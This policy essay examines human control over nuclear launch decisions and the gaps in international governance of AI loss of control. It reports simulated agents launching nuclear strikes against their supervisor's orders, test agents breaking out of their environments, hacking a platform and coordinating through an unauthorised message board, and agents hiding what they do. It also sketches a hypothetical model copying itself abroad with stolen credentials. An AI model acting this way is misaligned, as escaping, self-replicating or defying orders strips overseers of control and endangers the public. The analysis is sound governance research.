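A government that affirms human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons promises not to delegate that decision to a machine. The promise does not cover loss of control, which nobody chooses. A nuclear war could also begin without delegation or loss of control, if a leader ordered a strike because AI had produced a false warning or bad advice, or had helped to cause the crisis. In *Play to prevent*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Rautenbach expects that people in large nuclear states will, for the most part, still make the final decision, and therefore thinks it vital to find out where AI might mislead them.

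### Is it a norm on loss of control?

Delegation and loss of control can occur separately. The fully automatic version of Perimeter would have delegated the launch decision to a machine, but nobody would have lost control of it if it had worked as designed, because it would have launched in exactly the circumstances its designers had chosen. If an AI system escaped from its developer and shut down a country's power stations, people would have lost control of it, but no government would have broken a promise made in Lima, because none had let the system decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

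On this view, the principle restricts what governments may choose to do with their own weapons and is not a loss-of-control norm. It does not require them to test AI systems for dangerous tendencies or to make sure that somebody can shut those systems down.

The Lima statement can also be read as covering accidental loss of control. In it, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain" human control, and that verb describes a result. On this reading, a government that lost human control of a command system through carelessness would have failed to maintain it just as much as one that automated the decision on purpose.

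The principle also limits the damage that a loss of control could do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Stronger reasoning did not prevent this. Real agents could do the same only if they broke into a launch system or somebody connected them to one, and a state that keeps its promise would not connect them.

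*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) also argues from precedent, citing nuclear near-misses such as the 1979 alarm, that people must be able to say "no" to any autonomous AI system. On this view, the nuclear principle is the first official application of a general rule.

The first view better describes what governments have agreed. The word "maintain" could cover carelessness, but neither Washington nor Beijing has interpreted it that way. The principle limits delegation, and this limit would also contain one possible consequence of losing control of an AI system, but it does not make that loss less likely. Tests in 2026 suggest that advanced AI systems are becoming harder to oversee. In July, leading technologists warned in a statement quoted by Arms Control Today that automated research might speed up AI development "beyond our ability to understand or control the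 resulting systems".

Some cases fall between delegation and loss of control. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) examines AI agents that combine battlefield data from many sources for a commander. If the agents work out which data matter and how to interpret them, the person who signs off may have no real influence on the outcome. The paper calls that signature "little more than window-dressing". Adding AI agents to supervise the others does not solve the problem, because people would then oversee the supervisors rather than the judgements that determine what happens in battle.

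The paper describes staff adopting one useful tool after another. Each tool takes over a little of their judgement, though nobody decides to delegate it. The paper is about conventional warfare, but the same could happen in a nuclear command, and its government could still affirm human control in good faith.

### How much an alarm is worth

A false warning is the most familiar way a machine could contribute to a nuclear war that a person orders. Even an accurate warning system can mislead, for reasons shown by an example with invented numbers.

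Suppose a warning system checks for an attack once an hour, and the chance of a real attack at any one check is one in a million. The system detects 99% of real attacks, and it gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks when there is no attack.

A million hourly checks take about 114 years. In that time the system would on average meet one real attack, which it would almost certainly detect. It would also give about 100 false alarms, or one every 14 months. When an alarm sounds, therefore, the chance that it is right is only about 1%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

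P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

Suppose the leader's screen shows "99%". The engineer who put the number there may have meant that the system catches 99% of attacks. A leader with a few minutes to decide will probably think it means a 99% chance that missiles are on their way, when the true chance is about 1%.

The "99%" could also be the software's confidence that a track looks like a missile, since many AI classifiers produce a confidence score for each object they label. That score is reliable only to the extent that the present situation resembles the data the software learned from. Su and colleagues report a common concern that there have been too few nuclear crises to train such systems well.

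The result changes a great deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes one thing in the invented example.

| Change to the example | Chance that the alarm is right |
|---|---|
| No change | 1% |
| Better software cuts false alarms to one in a million checks | 50% |
| A second, equally good sensor with independent errors also gives an alarm | 99% |
| The second sensor also gives an alarm, but it repeats one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms | 9% |
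| A crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in 1,000 per check | 91% |

The second row shows the case for using AI in early warning. Software that removed 99 out of every 100 false alarms would be a great improvement, even though half of the remaining alarms would still be wrong. The third row shows the value of the American practice of using two sources that rely on different physics, which would make the leader's reading of the screen correct.

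But the sensors' errors have to be independent, and AI could make them less so without anyone noticing. If the same software interpreted both the infrared and the radar data, or if two programs had learned from the same simulated attacks, one mistake could appear in both channels. In the example, a small overlap is enough to reduce the chance from 99% to 9%.

The last row matters most for a leader, because a real attack would be much more likely during a crisis than in peacetime. The same alarm that a leader should ignore in peacetime would probably be right in a crisis. So the leader has to judge how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Sensors can't measure this, so the estimate has to come from intelligence, diplomacy and the leader's understanding of the adversary.

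Fabricated evidence, such as a forged recording of an enemy leader ordering an attack, could distort that judgement without altering any satellite data. If it persuaded a president that the chance of an attack was one in 1,000 when it was really one in a million, the president would think a false alarm was 91% likely to be real, when the correct estimate was 1%. A third country or an armed group without nuclear weapons could make such a forgery.

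An adversary could also tamper with the data used to train a warning or planning system. Su and colleagues point out that corrupted training data can skew a system's advice, and that the error can go unnoticed because the system is opaque. False intelligence can also arise by mistake, as in the boarding case that CNN reported, where an analyst's chatbot misidentified the cargo.

### Whether people question the machine

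All these dangers would be smaller if people reliably caught the machine's mistakes. Military history has examples of people accepting a machine's output when they should have questioned it (automation bias) and of people rejecting good advice because it came from a machine (algorithm aversion).

In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification of the Patriot air defence system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The crews' established practice was to rely on the automatic settings. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

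The largest experiment on the subject, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from details such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft and parts of it hidden. In most rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

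Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance that they would do so when the advice came from the AI was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most, so a little knowledge seems to make people more willing to defer until they know a lot about the subject. Because the advice was sometimes right, these figures show how often people deferred, not how often they made a mistake.

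In May 2025, Kahn and her co-authors gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Participants could check the answer themselves in the easier rounds, so to isolate mistakes, the researchers looked at cases in those rounds where the AI had contradicted a participant's first answer. The cadets wrongly switched to the AI's answer in 3.9% of these cases and the civilians in 9.0%.

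Those percentages include cases in which the AI was right, so they understate how often bad advice misled people. When Kahn and colleagues counted only the easier rounds with wrong AI advice, and adjusted for differences such as age and experience with AI, they estimated error rates of about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the civilians. The cadets also based their trust more on how thoroughly the adviser, human or machine, had been tested, as an army would want. Training plausibly produced this difference, but the experiment cannot prove it, because the cadets differed from the civilians in other ways and took the survey three years later.

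Both groups were much more likely to make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice, which the cadets did in 44% of the cases and the civilians in 45%.

In a nuclear warning centre, believing a false alarm could do more harm than doubting a real one. An officer who doubts a real alarm may lose the chance to launch before the missiles arrive, but a country with submarines at sea can still retaliate, whereas believing a false alarm may help to start a war. Some distrust of alarms is therefore healthy. The same distrust would be dangerous if the software correctly reported that there was no attack and frightened officers overruled it, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

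Identifying aircraft in an online survey differs greatly from taking part in a missile attack conference. Nobody's life depended on the answers, and the participants worked alone, whereas officers in a conference can question one another. The experiment also did not test whether people fail to act when a machine does not give a warning it should.

Kahn and colleagues cite an older finding, from a review of the research, that people make more of these errors with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. This is discouraging for early warning in particular. Better software would give fewer false alarms, but officers who had seen it work perfectly for years might find the next false alarm harder to doubt.

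### What language models recommend in a crisis

A leader also needs advice on how to respond, and AI could narrow or distort that advice. In his September editorial for Arms Control Today, Kimball warns that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a list of options that leaves out creative solutions a person might have found.

Researchers have looked for such a bias by putting large language models, the technology behind chatbots, into simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model ran all eight fictional nations. Over 14 turns, each nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Some simulations began after an invasion or a cyberattack, and others in peace.

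All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even from a peaceful start. The simulated nations often entered arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. The models justified some of these choices by citing deterrence or the advantage of striking first.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had human experts play a war game about a conflict between the United States and China, then had language models play the same roles. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended partly on their instructions, such as whether they had to simulate a discussion among the players or state their actions directly.

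The experiment that attracted the most attention came two years later. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers across 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

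Payne reports that 95% of the games reached tactical nuclear use (strikes of limited scope) and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

In scenarios without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious, lost every game against the other models and crossed the tactical threshold in only 17% of its games. When there was a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won most of them. Time is usually short in nuclear command, so an adviser that seemed restrained in tests might behave differently in a crisis with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the rest of the scenario.

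Three of the games ended in all-out nuclear war, but a model deliberately chose that outcome only once. Random accidents, which under the rules could push a nuclear action one to three steps up the ladder, caused the other two wars. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique, turned this count into a deliberately misleading headline to show how easily the study could support one. In one of the two cases, however, GPT-5.2 had already ordered multiple tactical nuclear strikes, so the accident made an existing nuclear war much larger.

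The 95% figure may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Payne counts every action at or above a certain step of the ladder as crossing the tactical threshold, and one of the higher steps is only a threat of strategic attack.

A larger test in August 2026 had much calmer results. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) had experts in international relations write 151 scenarios, about half on escalation and the rest on the spread and control of nuclear weapons. They put these scenarios to eight models, varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models chose to threaten nuclear use more often, in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

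GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, so the difference in their results cannot be due only to the choice of models. Payne's game rewarded escalation, because the side that took the stronger action generally gained territory, and a side that lost enough territory lost the game. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. In the later test, a model answered a single multiple-choice question with no opponent and nothing to win. Neither design is obviously closer to a real crisis, because real leaders face an opponent over many moves but don't win a game by taking territory.

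Inconsistency is the most worrying result of the later test for anyone who wanted to use such a model as an adviser. Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something else in others, although only the order of the options had changed. An officer who asked once could not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Consistency did not guarantee restraint either, since the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose nuclear use most often.

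The models also chose a nuclear option more often for some countries than for others, averaging 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not claim to know whether this gap is a prejudice from the models' training or reflects real differences in doctrine. Sentences describing a threat to the state's survival and mentioning a nuclear strike as an option raised the rate for some models by up to eight percentage points.

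Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer a plausible explanation for the models' aggressiveness. Language models learn from published writing about nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than how to back down. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them. Officials voice their doubts in private, so a model trained on the public record learns the exaggerated claims but not the doubts.

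They also argue that people have misunderstood what such experiments measure. A war game is a way to study how humans decide under pressure. When language models play each other, the results are about language models and are only weak evidence of how a president or a general would behave.

The experiments are even weaker evidence about real command systems. Their results do not apply to software that recognises missile tracks, which works on sensor data and does not play the part of a national leader. A planning tool built for STRATCOM would have its own instructions, classified data and restrictions, and STRATCOM staff could discard its suggestions. None of the war games tested whether a person who read a model's advice would follow it. The war games are good evidence that an ordinary commercial model is an unreliable adviser on nuclear escalation, but they cannot show how likely AI is to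 cause a nuclear war. Results for one version of a model also may not hold for the next.

### Dangers that begin outside nuclear command

A crisis could also start where nobody is thinking about nuclear decisions, for example if an AI agent disrupted a command network. *AI, Nuclear Risks, and the NPT*, by LCNP, a lawyers' group that campaigns for disarmament, warns that somebody could probe, degrade or compromise systems linked to nuclear infrastructure. The intruder could be a hostile government's agent that did more than its operators intended, or one that had escaped control altogether. It might go unnoticed for weeks, as did the OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian health institute's portal.

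Military networks ought to be much harder to enter, but the effects of a break-in could be far worse. Destroying an enemy's communications is a likely first move in a nuclear attack. A leader who suddenly lost contact with the missile forces during a crisis might conclude that such an attack had begun and order retaliation while it was still possible. This is the clearest way a true loss of control could lead to nuclear war, and the principle offers no protection against it, because a person would still have made the decision, as the Lima statement requires.

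A conventional war could escalate too. Arms Control Today warns that autonomous weapons with AI-generated targeting plans might attack a rival's nuclear infrastructure and provoke a nuclear response. Its example is India's attack on a Pakistani air base in May 2025, though no public account suggests that a machine chose the target. An attacker might not know that a target has a nuclear role. Software that ranked radars and communication sites by military value could rank one highly for purely conventional reasons, even though the site also served the nuclear forces.

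Bessent's rule on major military operations would address part of this danger, but it would help less with small clashes between drones or ships that later escalate.

AI can also raise the risk of war without malfunctioning or attacking anything. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate. Submarines and mobile missile launchers provide that confidence because they are hard to find. If AI could combine satellite images, sonar and other data well enough to track them, a rival might be able to destroy them all at once.

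Governments and analysts in several countries take this seriously. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which argued that AI and better sensors could expose the missile submarines the United States relies on and recommended adding mobile missiles on land. They also cite researchers at Tsinghua University in China, who described growing fears in China and Russia that the United States would learn to track the mobile land missiles those two countries rely on. A British parliamentary committee acknowledged in 2023 that AI might make a nuclear-armed adversary more likely to strike first in a crisis.

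A state that fears for its deterrent can build more missiles or move them around more, which is expensive but doesn't reduce the time its leaders have to think. It can also prepare to launch on warning, which protects the missiles but makes a false alarm far more dangerous. At worst, a leader who expected to lose the missiles anyway might use them first.

These reactions depend on what a government believes its rival's surveillance can do, even if that belief is wrong. A government that overestimated the surveillance could keep its missiles ready for immediate launch because of a threat that did not exist.

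## Why the wider risk of losing control of AI has no forum

Governments have forums for nuclear weapons, military AI and civilian AI, but no international body is responsible for a general-purpose model that escapes its operators' control. One explanation is that the forums' mandates leave a gap. Nuclear forums can discuss only nuclear matters, and the NPT works by consensus. Military AI forums deal with weapons and how people use them, while civilian AI bodies must exclude the armed forces. An escaped model does not fit clearly within any of these mandates, because it may have nothing to do with nuclear weapons, nobody is using it as a weapon, and it may not remain a purely civilian matter.

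This describes the mandates correctly but overstates the gap. In September 2026, a UN scientific panel and the Security Council both took up loss of control. Governments still have no body that could set limits for AI developers worldwide or direct a response. The mandates alone can't explain that, because governments wrote them.

### Nuclear and military forums

At NPT meetings, AI comes up only where it affects disarmament, the spread of nuclear weapons or civilian nuclear energy. *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process* (Alvira, 2025) found that the parties had discussed only AI's military uses and keeping a human in the loop. At the preparatory meeting in spring 2025, Costa Rica wanted AI brought urgently into the governance of non-proliferation, and the African Group wanted full and meaningful human control over nuclear weapons and their delivery systems. Both requests concerned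 nuclear dangers. A government that wanted to discuss commercial AI models would need to show a connection to the treaty, and even then any of the 191 parties could keep the subject out of a final document.

Alvira quotes Lindsay Rand of the Carnegie Endowment, who argued that raising AI in formal nuclear talks could undermine what consensus exists on reducing nuclear risks. Alvira replies that the treaty would fall behind the technology if its parties avoided the subject, but recommends starting with something uncontroversial, such as using AI to help the inspectors who check that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. If that is a realistic first step, the parties are a long way from addressing commercial models.

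The P5 process is informal, so the five powers could discuss any subject there. But when the United States tried to bring AI into it in March 2023, it raised military uses of AI and the danger of irresponsible use in nuclear operations.

Military AI has its own forums. The talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also work by consensus, deal with lethal autonomous weapons. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which more than 40 countries had endorsed by November 2023, sets out non-binding principles for armed forces. The REAIM summits address much the same issues.

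These forums all deal with cases where an armed force has decided to use AI. Diplomats can ask whether the commander had enough information, or whether an operator could have called off the attack. Those questions don't apply to a model that has escaped, because no commander is in charge of it.

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly asked governments for their views on military AI. Its resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, applies to the technology from design to decommissioning but "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain".

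### Civilian bodies that must leave out the military

Eight months later, the UN General Assembly again kept military and civilian AI separate. Its resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), set up two bodies "limited to the non-military domain". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who review research and publish an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and others together for up to two days a year.

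Negotiators made this exclusion stricter over successive drafts. In the second revised draft of the UN General Assembly resolution, "non-military domain" described only an earlier UN agreement, the Global Digital Compact. In the third draft, the resolution itself "focuses on" civilian AI and "does not touch" military development or use. The final version also restricts what the Panel and the Dialogue may do. The drafts do not show which governments wanted the stricter exclusion, though any country with a large military AI programme had a reason to.

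European rules have similar exclusions. The Council of Europe's convention on AI leaves out national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Much of the problem still falls under the Act, because a company that sells the same model to hospitals and armies has to follow the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The code of practice that accompanies those rules treats loss of control as a risk for developers to assess. Loss of control therefore has a regulator for models on the European market, but nothing comparable exists worldwide.

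The two UN resolutions divide AI by what people use it for, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use. The same model might summarise patients' records for one customer and satellite images for another, and a copy that has escaped human control has no customer.

Despite its civilian mandate, the Panel took up loss of control in its first brief, which was about a real incident. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share models, according to UN News' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes how the agents had broken out of their test environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

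*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release on the brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. This is closer to the European code's definition than to that of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because it does not require a catastrophe. The Panel found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. It did not predict a severe loss of control. The Panel is barred from military subjects, but it came close to one in this first brief when it suggested that AI safety may be becoming "a matter of collective security", which is the Security Council's business.

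The Panel can describe such a problem but cannot recommend a response, because the resolution requires its annual report to be "non-prescriptive". The two chairs of each Dialogue write a summary of it. The best opportunity may come in 2027, when the chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI. The Assembly may decide soon afterwards whether the two bodies continue on their present terms.

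### Texts that already mention control

In November 2023, a year before the Lima statement, the United States and China were among 28 countries that joined the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They recognised that the most advanced AI models could cause serious harm, including through unintended problems of control when a model does not follow human intentions. This covers much more of the danger than the Lima statement, but the signatories agreed only to study the risks together, develop their own policies and keep meeting. It is hard to see how a government could break with these commitments, whereas it could break with the Lima statement, in which Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

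The summit still led to the series of expert assessments that includes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and companies made voluntary safety commitments at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024. The summits then turned to other subjects. In the final statement of the Paris summit of February 2025, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*, governments praised Bletchley and Seoul and noted the "voluntary commitments" made there. The United States and Britain did not sign the statement. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes discussions of risk in Paris as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Companies and researchers used nearby hotels to present their work on security threats.

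Governments returned to the subject after the Hugging Face incident. On 21 September 2026, the leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It extends the Lima principle to all AI: "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control."

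These leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution". The institution would set standards, make verification possible and call states together when a model crossed a capability threshold. The twenty governments presumably asked for this because they thought no suitable body existed. But they made no definite commitments themselves. None of the twenty has nuclear weapons, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

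Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France, which held the presidency, had to show that the subject belonged there. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. This gave the Council a reason to meet, but the argument is about people misusing AI and does not establish that a model acting against everyone's wishes threatens international peace.

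The Council could be a powerful forum. Its decisions can bind every UN member, and its five permanent members, each with a veto, are the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers. But the meeting was a briefing, and the two most important members disagreed about what should follow. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Xinhua reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, with the UN as the main channel.

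The Paris Call of November 2026 goes into more detail than any of these statements. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), governments and companies promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models. The version on Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine countries, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States and China did not sign. The framework is to cover "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control", so two nuclear powers, Britain and France, have accepted a text that addresses the wider risk.

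Some of its promises call for specific actions. Signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers promised to install emergency shutdown mechanisms for models "within their control", including those still in training or used only by their own staff. An outsider could at least ask a company whether it had installed them. But the promise doesn't cover the most serious case, because a copy that has escaped is no longer within the developer's control.

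The wording on incidents is much weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing information on "AI control incidents" and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no deadline, did not define an incident and did not say which risks would be too great to accept. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the document was weak. That criticism is right about the response to an escaped model, but the promise on shutdown mechanisms is more substantial, although it is also voluntary.

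Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for something more ambitious. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council on 24 November that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify risks, and work towards a global framework with independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported that he had asked the day before for such a framework within a year. In the Council speech, he also insisted that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons and repeated a call for negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons.

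The speech covered nuclear, conventional and civilian uses of AI together, which the mandates of most UN bodies would not allow. But a Secretary-General can't commit governments to anything, and negotiations will start only if member states decide to start them.

None of these texts gives an international body authority over the wider risk, and the Lima statement did not create such a body either. Perry World House points out that governments have not yet formally committed to renouncing even AI that launches nuclear weapons by itself. The Lima statement is stronger than these texts mainly because the United States and China both accepted it and because it covers something each government controls directly.

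### A model that copies itself out of a ministry

Suppose a health ministry runs a commercial AI model on its own servers and lets it act as an agent with access to other computers. The agent copies the model to rented servers in two other countries. The ministry switches off its own system, but an unknown number of copies keep running and use stolen credentials to pay for more computing power.

Technicians at the ministry, the developer and the companies that own the servers would act first, followed by national cybersecurity agencies and the police. They might solve the problem within days. An international forum would matter if the copies kept spreading, if a country refused to help, or if other governments needed to know what to look for.

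| Forum | Could it take up the case? | What could it do? |
|---|---|---|
| NPT meetings | Only if the copies affected nuclear weapons or facilities | Discuss it, next in 2028 |
| Military AI forums | No, because no armed force is involved | Nothing |
| UN scientific panel | Yes | Publish an assessment |
| Global Dialogue | Yes | Discuss it at its next annual meeting |
| European Union | Yes, if the developer sells the model there | Investigate the developer, ask it to withdraw the model and fine it |
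| Paris Call signatories | Yes | Share information, though they have no agreed procedure |
| US–China incident channel | Perhaps, once it works, if both count this as an incident | Pass on a warning |
| Security Council | Yes, if members see a threat to international peace | Anything from a statement to binding measures, subject to five vetoes |

Several bodies could therefore take up the case, but most could only discuss it. The European Union has powers over the developer, but the developer can no longer reach the copies of the model, so withdrawing it from sale would not stop them. Only the Security Council could require a country to shut down servers on its territory. It would first have to agree that the matter was serious enough, and by then the copies might have moved.

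If the same model were used by a defence ministry rather than the health ministry, the Panel could not examine that use, but the military AI forums could. Once the copies reached a commercial data centre, the Panel might be able to study what they did there, but probably not the military system they came from. The military forums could study that system but have no remit for the data centre. An investigation covering both the military system and the data centre would be the most useful to other governments.

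The UN bodies could investigate the risk despite the limits of their mandates if they wanted to. Two panels could share their findings, or the General Assembly could adopt a resolution that covered both halves of the issue. The mandates would still slow an investigation and give a reluctant government grounds to object.

A milder real case shows how governments can learn of an incident at present. At a press conference in New York on 23 September, the day the Security Council met on AI, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the OpenAI agent's break-in at the health institute. Other governments could read about the break-in in the news.

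### Why governments have not created a forum

The mandates alone do not explain why the wider risk of losing control of AI has no forum, because governments have created new bodies for AI since 2023 and could have asked one of them to address it.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the UN Panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident concentrates on an abstract danger of losing control and turns a company's failings into a technical mystery. They would look first to corporate liability, which courts and regulators already know how to apply. They and the Panel disagree partly about emphasis, since the Panel's own "default interpretation" is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. But the disagreement affects the choice of forum, because national law may be enough if the problem is careless companies, whereas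 agents that develop their own goals and cross borders would call for an international response.

Such doubt helps explain why speakers at the 2025 Paris summit dismissed existential risk as science fiction. It explains less about late 2026. In the General Assembly's debate that September, 128 of 194 speakers raised AI, up from five in 2022. This does not show that they feared losing control of it, since many were probably thinking of jobs or access to the technology. But the United States and China had agreed to warn each other of incidents, which suggests that both thought serious ones were possible.

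A second explanation is that private companies build these systems and keep changing them. A government can promise not to automate its own missiles because it owns them. To promise that no AI model will escape, it has to supervise companies, some of which know far more about the models than its officials do. But private ownership has not prevented international rules elsewhere. Guterres cited aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as technologies that people trust because governments held their makers to account. Some AI companies are asking for rules. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Security Council for common standards and a fast system for reporting incidents.

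The speed of change is a bigger obstacle. Perry World House finds the slowness of armed forces reassuring, but that reassurance does not apply to commercial models, which a company can release to millions of customers as soon as they are ready. A forum that met once a year would always be discussing older systems. It could still agree on how to report and classify incidents, since those procedures need not change with every model.

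It is also hard to name an act that governments could forbid to prevent a loss of control. A government can follow a rule that no machine may launch nuclear weapons, but a rule that no model may escape is closer to a rule against accidents. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, seemed to recognise this problem when he spoke to the Council. He named both misuse and loss of control as major risks, but his example of a narrow agreement that every country could support was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, a form of misuse.

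Governments can agree about accidents without forbidding any new act, though. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, they adopted a convention requiring states to notify one another of nuclear accidents that might affect other countries. Radiation had already crossed borders, and governments had a standing organisation, the International Atomic Energy Agency, where they could negotiate the convention. AI has no such organisation, and the incidents of 2026 were far less frightening. The lack of a forbidden act therefore explains why the wider risk has no counterpart to the Lima sentence, but it doesn't explain well why that risk has no forum.

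Countries without nuclear weapons have long distrusted rules made by the countries that have them, and AI causes similar resentment. Fu told the Council that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and criticised "exclusive" small groups that force others to choose sides. Fu was speaking for one of the two leading AI powers, but other countries are receptive to the complaint. The September call for control included a promise not to widen the gap in access to AI, and much of the Global Dialogue's mandate concerns help for developing countries.

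This distrust makes it unlikely that a text like the Paris Call, backed by nine governments, will become a rule for all states. But it does not explain the lack of a universal forum, because developing countries would have the most influence in one. They were also among the strongest supporters of human control at the NPT meetings, and in this case the resistance has come from powerful states.

The remaining explanation, the race between the United States and China, fits the record best. Most of the countries that have called for an international institution are not competing to build the most advanced models. The United States leads that competition and has the most to lose from a limit, and Trump has said that new guardrails might cause it to lose that lead. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States also asked the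 G20 not to govern AI, and that Kratsios rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Reuters describes the two countries as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to market forces.

The race only partly explains the lack of a forum. It gives each country a reason to refuse a limit that its rival might ignore, but both might gain from a limit that bound them equally. The United States has also been willing to work with China directly. Before the September summit, it proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. It seems to object mainly to an international body that could tell it what to do. The military exclusions in the UN mandates would also suit any country that wants to keep its armed forces' use of AI out of such a body's reach.

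China supports a global forum in principle and has helped to found one. At the Security Council, Fu described the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and invited more countries to join. States could eventually use it to discuss the wider risk of losing control of AI. But the United States, home to most of the companies building the most capable models, rejects global governance of AI at the UN and is unlikely to accept it from an organisation in Shanghai.

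## Whether the principle can be checked and widened

Outsiders can't tell whether a nuclear-armed state keeps its promise of human control, and none of the main proposals would fully change that. Most would have states test their own command systems, put barriers between software and weapons, or explain their safeguards to one another. Some would also widen the principle to cover other military decisions, or the warnings and advice that reach a leader. Covering warnings and advice would address more of the danger of nuclear war, but governments would find compliance even harder to prove.

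### Two command posts that look the same

Suppose two countries have identical command posts. In both, software combines satellite and radar data and recommends whether to report an attack, and an officer presses a button to approve or reject the recommendation. In the first country, officers approve almost every recommendation within seconds. In the second, they compare each recommendation with other evidence and sometimes reject it.

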